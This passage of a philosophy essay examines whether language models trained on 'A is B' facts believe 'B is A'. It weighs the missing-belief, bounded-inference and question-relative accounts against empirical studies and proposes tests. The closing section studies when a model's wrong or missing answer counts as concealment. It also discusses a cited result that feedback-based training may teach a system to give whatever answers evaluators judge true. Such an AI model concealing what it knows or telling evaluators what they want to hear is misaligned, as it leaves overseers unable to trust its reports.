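The model behaves quite differently in the two situations, but the rows for implicit belief and step-bounded belief each have the same entry in both columns, so neither notion can explain the difference.

The stored-sentence view distinguishes the original from the converse, but it excludes too much of what people believe. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) point out that someone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly also believes that Fido is a dog. Many logics of explicit belief can't predict this. One could account for such beliefs by adding inference rules to the stored sentences, as Konolige did. But the model can evidently reverse a sentence, so it would then count as believing the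 converse, and we should expect it to name the director.

An interpretationist can still say that the model believes the original sentence despite its failure, since Cherniak's minimal standard allows a believer to miss some consequences. It is harder to judge whether the model believes the converse, because we don't yet know how the model would act on it.

### One proposition and two questions

On a coarse view of content such as Stalnaker's, there is no separate reverse belief for the model to lack. "Daphne is the director of the film" and "The director of the film is Daphne" are true in the same possible worlds, so they express one proposition, which the model either believes or doesn't.

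The two sentences about Daphne are equivalent, because if she is *the* director of the film, then the film's director is Daphne. But Jeon and colleagues warn that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B", and that an invalid reversal may only test whether a model reverses things it shouldn't. For example, "Alice's mother is Mary" doesn't imply that Mary has only one child, so it isn't enough to answer "Who is Mary's only child?"

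Stalnaker's metalinguistic reply doesn't help much either. It requires the model to be unsure what "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" means, but the model answers that question when the training sentence comes before it. A defender of coarse content therefore has to say that the model has the information but can use it for only some questions.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a large test around a similar idea. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, and treated each as a single proposition about two items. A direct question asks for the item that comes second in the original text, and a reverse question asks for the item that comes first.

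By their definitions, a model *encodes* a fact if it usually supplies the second item after reading the passage that leads up to it. It *knows* the fact only if it usually gets all four questions about it right, two direct and two reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded at least 95 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they didn't reason first.

By these definitions, our model encodes the fact about Daphne but doesn't know it, so its error is a failure of recall. But the error would count as failed recall even if the model had no link from the film to Daphne, because the tests of encoding only check whether the model can produce the second item. We need other evidence to find out whether the model has any link from the title to the name.

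### The case for a missing belief

The best evidence that the reverse belief is missing is that training a model on a sentence saying "Daphne directed the film" doesn't make her name more probable after a description of her. If the model had even a weak belief about who directed the film, we would expect the correct name to become slightly more probable. Berglund and colleagues compared only 30 names in each run, so they could have missed a very small increase, but the difference they found was usually in the wrong direction.

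"The Reversal Curse" also cites studies that used other methods. Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how much each training text influences a model's output. Texts that mentioned two items in the same order as the test were far more influential than texts that mentioned them in the reverse order. Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts directly in a model's weights, and the edits didn't carry over to the reverse direction. Mor Geva and colleagues describe stored facts as directed pairs of a key and a value. If that is right, "Daphne Barrington" is a key that retrieves the film, but the film's title doesn't retrieve her name.

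Berglund and colleagues call the training update "myopic" because it depends only on predicting the film from Daphne, not on having to predict Daphne from the film later.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that even models that had learned to answer in both directions store each direction as a separate entry. This suggests that our model has an entry for only one direction and needs a second to answer in reverse.

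This evidence supports the claim that the model lacks a link from the title to the name. It shows that the belief is missing only if having the belief requires such a link. Jack, who can't name the person in apartment 23-H, also has no quick way to get from the apartment to Beatrice Ogden, but we wouldn't say he has no information about who lives there.

The models that Lin and colleagues tested are in a similar position. After training on text that put each name before its description, they almost never produced the name from the description, but they usually picked it out of four options. They must have had some information connecting the two, which somehow affected their answers once the name was shown.

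### One step and a long search

Our model can reverse the sentence when it appears in the prompt, so it can apparently make the inference. This suggests that it has what it needs but is limited in some way when it has to work from memory.

Some models fail to complete the converse even when the prompt states the premise. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that GPT-2 strongly preferred the wrong name when the prompt stated how a father and son were related and then began the converse. The ability also depends on training. Yihua Zhu and colleagues raised their models' success at completing such converses from 13.5 to 95 per cent by describing each training family in ten differently worded paragraphs instead of one. If a model fails even with the premise in the prompt, Konolige's diagnosis of a missing inference rule may well be right.

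For a model that passes, a limit on inference steps can't explain the failure, since reversal takes one step wherever the premise is. The model first has to recall the premise, but the cue for recalling it is Daphne's name, which is what the question asks for. So the model never reaches the inference.

Failing to reach a stored belief is an ordinary problem for anything with a large memory. In a paper that Elga and Rayo cite, Cherniak argued that creatures with minds organised at all like ours constantly have to find relevant memories quickly. They can't search everything, so what they find depends on the circumstances.

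If retrieval is the problem, a model should be able to answer by recalling people one at a time until it reaches the right one. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained a model to do this. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts about 120 of the invented celebrities, and had it practise producing names at random so that it could come up with any of them. They then gave it a few examples of written reasoning that proposes candidates and checks them, and rewarded it for correct answers. They tested it on 30 people whose names it had never had to produce from a description.

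In one successful attempt, the model had to name the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect, that Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards and that Maxwell Alderwood wrote mysteries, and rejected each of them. It went through many more people, rejecting Alderwood a second time, and always went from the name to the description, which is the direction it had learned. It had a premise to reverse only after it found a description that matched.

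Such a search is long and easy to get wrong. A model that went through 120 names in random order, without repeating any, would recall about 60 on average before finding the right one. If it wrongly accepted 2 per cent of unsuitable candidates, its chance of rejecting 60 in a row would be 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 per cent.

The results fit this picture. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model failed even with 16 attempts at each question. The model trained to reason did better, but its accuracy on a single attempt was low, and it still did much worse than a model with all the facts in its prompt. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute this to the model often checking candidates badly and being unable to check a name it never generates.

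Their other experiment is even harder to explain by a limit on the number of reasoning steps. It used an invented hierarchy of categories, like one in which dogs are a type of mammal and mammals are warm-blooded. The model's written reasoning worked well on reversed questions that could also be answered indirectly, through several other facts. It worked much less well when the only way to the answer was to reverse a single fact. If the number of steps were the problem, the questions with an indirect route should have been harder.

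The model also kept its advantage on a second hierarchy, which it had learned but had never been rewarded for reasoning about. So the rewards had taught it a way of searching its memory, not just the answers to particular questions.

One can still defend bounded inference by counting each recall as a step. The model would then need about 60 steps for the Kraken question, but only one when the fact is in its prompt. This count depends on how the model's memory works, which we can't work out from the sentences or the rules of inference. Schwarz worries that differences in what people can access may reflect such lower-level facts and have no simple description at the level of beliefs. Reversals do have a fairly simple description, which is that recall has to start from whatever came first in training, but this describes the model's history rather than its beliefs.

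### Recognising an answer

The model may instead have the information but be able to use it only for some tasks. Stalnaker's example of the factors of 1591, which are much easier to confirm than to find, suggests this description. Elga and Rayo give a similar example about a crossword. Two people both know how to spell "dreamt", and both could say straight away that it is an English word ending in MT. When they see four blanks followed by MT, one of them writes DREA at once and the other gets nowhere. They have the same information, but only one of them can use it to fill in the blanks.

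Calderon and colleagues found this pattern in current models. Of the facts GPT-5 encoded, it could recall the answer to a direct question for 82.9 per cent and to a reverse question for 74 per cent. The gap is much smaller than for invented people, probably because many facts on Wikipedia also appear elsewhere in the other order. When the questions were multiple-choice, the reverse ones were no harder than the direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them.

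They infer that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. That doesn't follow, because a model could answer by checking each option in the direction it learned.

But this doesn't undermine the comparison with 1591. Someone who confirms the factors also works in the easy direction, by multiplying them. We can say she has the information to answer one question but not the other without supposing she has a hidden ability to factorise.

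The results also partly address the worry that access tables are just lists of behaviour. Calderon and colleagues compared two phrasings of each question, one close to the original text and one more natural, and found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. A table for these models therefore needs separate rows for the direction of a question and for whether it offers answer options, but perhaps not for each phrasing.

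On Hoek's account, the model has an answer to "What is Daphne known for?" but not to "Who directed the film?", much as Juliet recognised Romeo's number but couldn't recall it. But suppose the model can say what each of 120 people is known for. If we treat this as an answer to one big question, "What is each of these people known for?", then the model also has an answer to "Which of them directed the film?", because any complete answer to the big question settles the smaller one, and on Hoek's account people believe every part of what they believe. To avoid this result, we have to credit the model with 120 separate answers that it hasn't put together. That seems right, since the model trained by Chaudhry and colleagues puts them together by going through the list.

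The question-relative account of belief is weaker at prediction. Lin and colleagues found that some models could produce a name but not pick it from a list. The account gives us no reason to expect this, though we can add a row to the table for it afterwards.

### Could the model know and not say?

Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has learned to imitate what people write might have inferred that the film's director is Daphne and still not "tell us" when we ask.

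The model could hold the reverse belief and fail to state it, but this doesn't fit the evidence well. A person who knew the director's name would normally give it when asked, so a model that imitates people has no obvious reason to leave it out. Multiple-choice questions should remove any such reason, because they list every option. Lin and colleagues note that a model that merely avoided unlikely answers should show what it knows in this format, but their models did so only when the names had come first in training.

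Training that rewards correct answers should also bring out an answer the model already has. The model trained by Chaudhry and colleagues still did poorly on single attempts, which is harder to explain if it had the answers all along. In their example, its reasoning rejects many names before finding the right one, but this is weaker evidence because they had trained it on examples that search in this way.

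### Tests that could separate the views

Each view leads to predictions about the model's behavior in other situations. Here, "missing belief" means the model has no usable information about who directed the film, and "bounded inference" includes the computation needed to search memory.

| Test | Missing belief | Bounded inference | Question-relative belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention Daphne before asking about the film | no help | helps, because her name brings back the premise | helps, because different information is now available |
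| Ask the model to confirm the answer instead of producing it | no better than guessing | easier, because there are fewer people to check | may be easier or harder |
| Teach it the reversed sentence | no faster than teaching a false pairing | faster only if it can search while it learns | no clear prediction |
| Give it a decision that depends on who directed the film | doesn't use the fact | uses it if it has time to search | uses it when the decision raises a question it can answer |

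Researchers have compared models' ability to confirm a name with their ability to produce it, and the results are evidence against the information being completely absent. These experiments come close to the test that mentions the name first, since the multiple-choice questions include the right name among four, and the model that searches its memory generates names itself. A cleaner test would mention one person before each question, sometimes the right one and sometimes not, because the model might otherwise get the answer right by repeating the name it has just read.

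One could also vary the number of options. If the model checks each name in turn, it should do worse with 50 options than with four, especially when it has to answer immediately. If it has a direct link from the title to the name, the number of options should matter much less.

The learning test would follow the baboon experiment, in which the animals learned reversed pairs faster when the pairs were consistent with what they already knew. After training a model on the original sentences, one could teach it true reversals for some people in the set, such as "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington", and reversals with the wrong names for others. Familiar names and descriptions would help equally in both cases, so if the model learned the true pairings faster, it must have stored something that the probability test didn't detect. Berglund et al., Lin et al. and Chaudhry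 et al. don't report such a comparison.

They don't report testing decisions either. Smolin and Wilder tested decisions, but only about patients, games and experiments described in the prompt, so their models didn't have to reverse anything they had learned in training. To test our model, we could tell it that a festival wants to seat the director of "A Journey Through Time" in the front row. In one version it would pick the guest from a list, and in another it would write the name on the place card itself. If it picked Daphne from the list but couldn't write her name on the card, it would be using the fact only when her name was in the prompt.

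A further version could let the model look up the answer for a small fee. Elga and Rayo describe a case in which Watson has seconds to solve a logic puzzle or Moriarty will set off a bomb, and the solution is on a note beside him. Watson should obviously read the note, but standard decision theory implies that he gains nothing by doing so, because it treats him as already certain of the solution. On Elga and Rayo's account, a choice is rational if it is best given the information available to the person in that situation. By that standard, our model should pay to look up the director when it has only the title, but not pay when asked what Daphne directed. If it did both, it would be acting sensibly on what it could access each time, even though the same fact answers both questions.

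### When is a wrong or missing answer dishonest?

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest AI system as one that accurately reports its beliefs about the world, so an honest system can have false beliefs. They assume that every system makes the best possible use of its model of the world, and set aside differences in logical skill. Under that assumption, a system that has learned that Daphne directed the film would misreport its beliefs if it said it didn't know who the director was.

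Our model doesn't meet the assumption. If we judged its honesty by everything that follows from what it has learned, it would be dishonest whenever it missed a consequence. By that standard, a mathematician who says she doesn't know whether a conjecture is true would be dishonest if it followed from her axioms. The model's honesty depends on its accessible beliefs, meaning those it could have used when it answered. If it can't recall Daphne from the title alone, "I don't know" is an honest answer.

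Whether the reverse belief seems to be missing depends partly on how much effort we allow the model. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models could recall 10 to 20 per cent of the facts only if they reasoned first, and that reasoning narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine percentage points to two. A model that answers "I don't know" without trying hasn't lied, but "I can't recall" would be more accurate. "I have never come across this film" would be false, though the model may not be able to tell that it is.

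Confidently giving a wrong name is worse. Suppose the model states as fact that Xavier Pendleton directed the film, but gives his name only a slightly higher probability than many others. Its answer then misrepresents how sure it is, and would do so equally if the model had never been trained on anything about Daphne. The model isn't withholding a belief about her that it could have reported.

To show that the model is concealing the answer, we need evidence that the answer was available when we asked. It would be evidence of this if the model wrote in its reasoning that Daphne directed the film, then answered that it had no idea who did. The reasoning and the answer should come from the same run, because Smolin and Wilder found that a model's estimates depend partly on the reasoning it has just written. It isn't enough that the fact was in the training data, or that the model mentions the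 film when we ask about Daphne.

If the model names Daphne after further training, that doesn't show it was concealing her name before. Chaudhry and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers, and it gave more of them because it had learned to search its memory. Such rewards don't guarantee honesty either. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can do so, even if all the feedback is correct. The system may instead learn to give whatever answers its evaluators would judge to be true.
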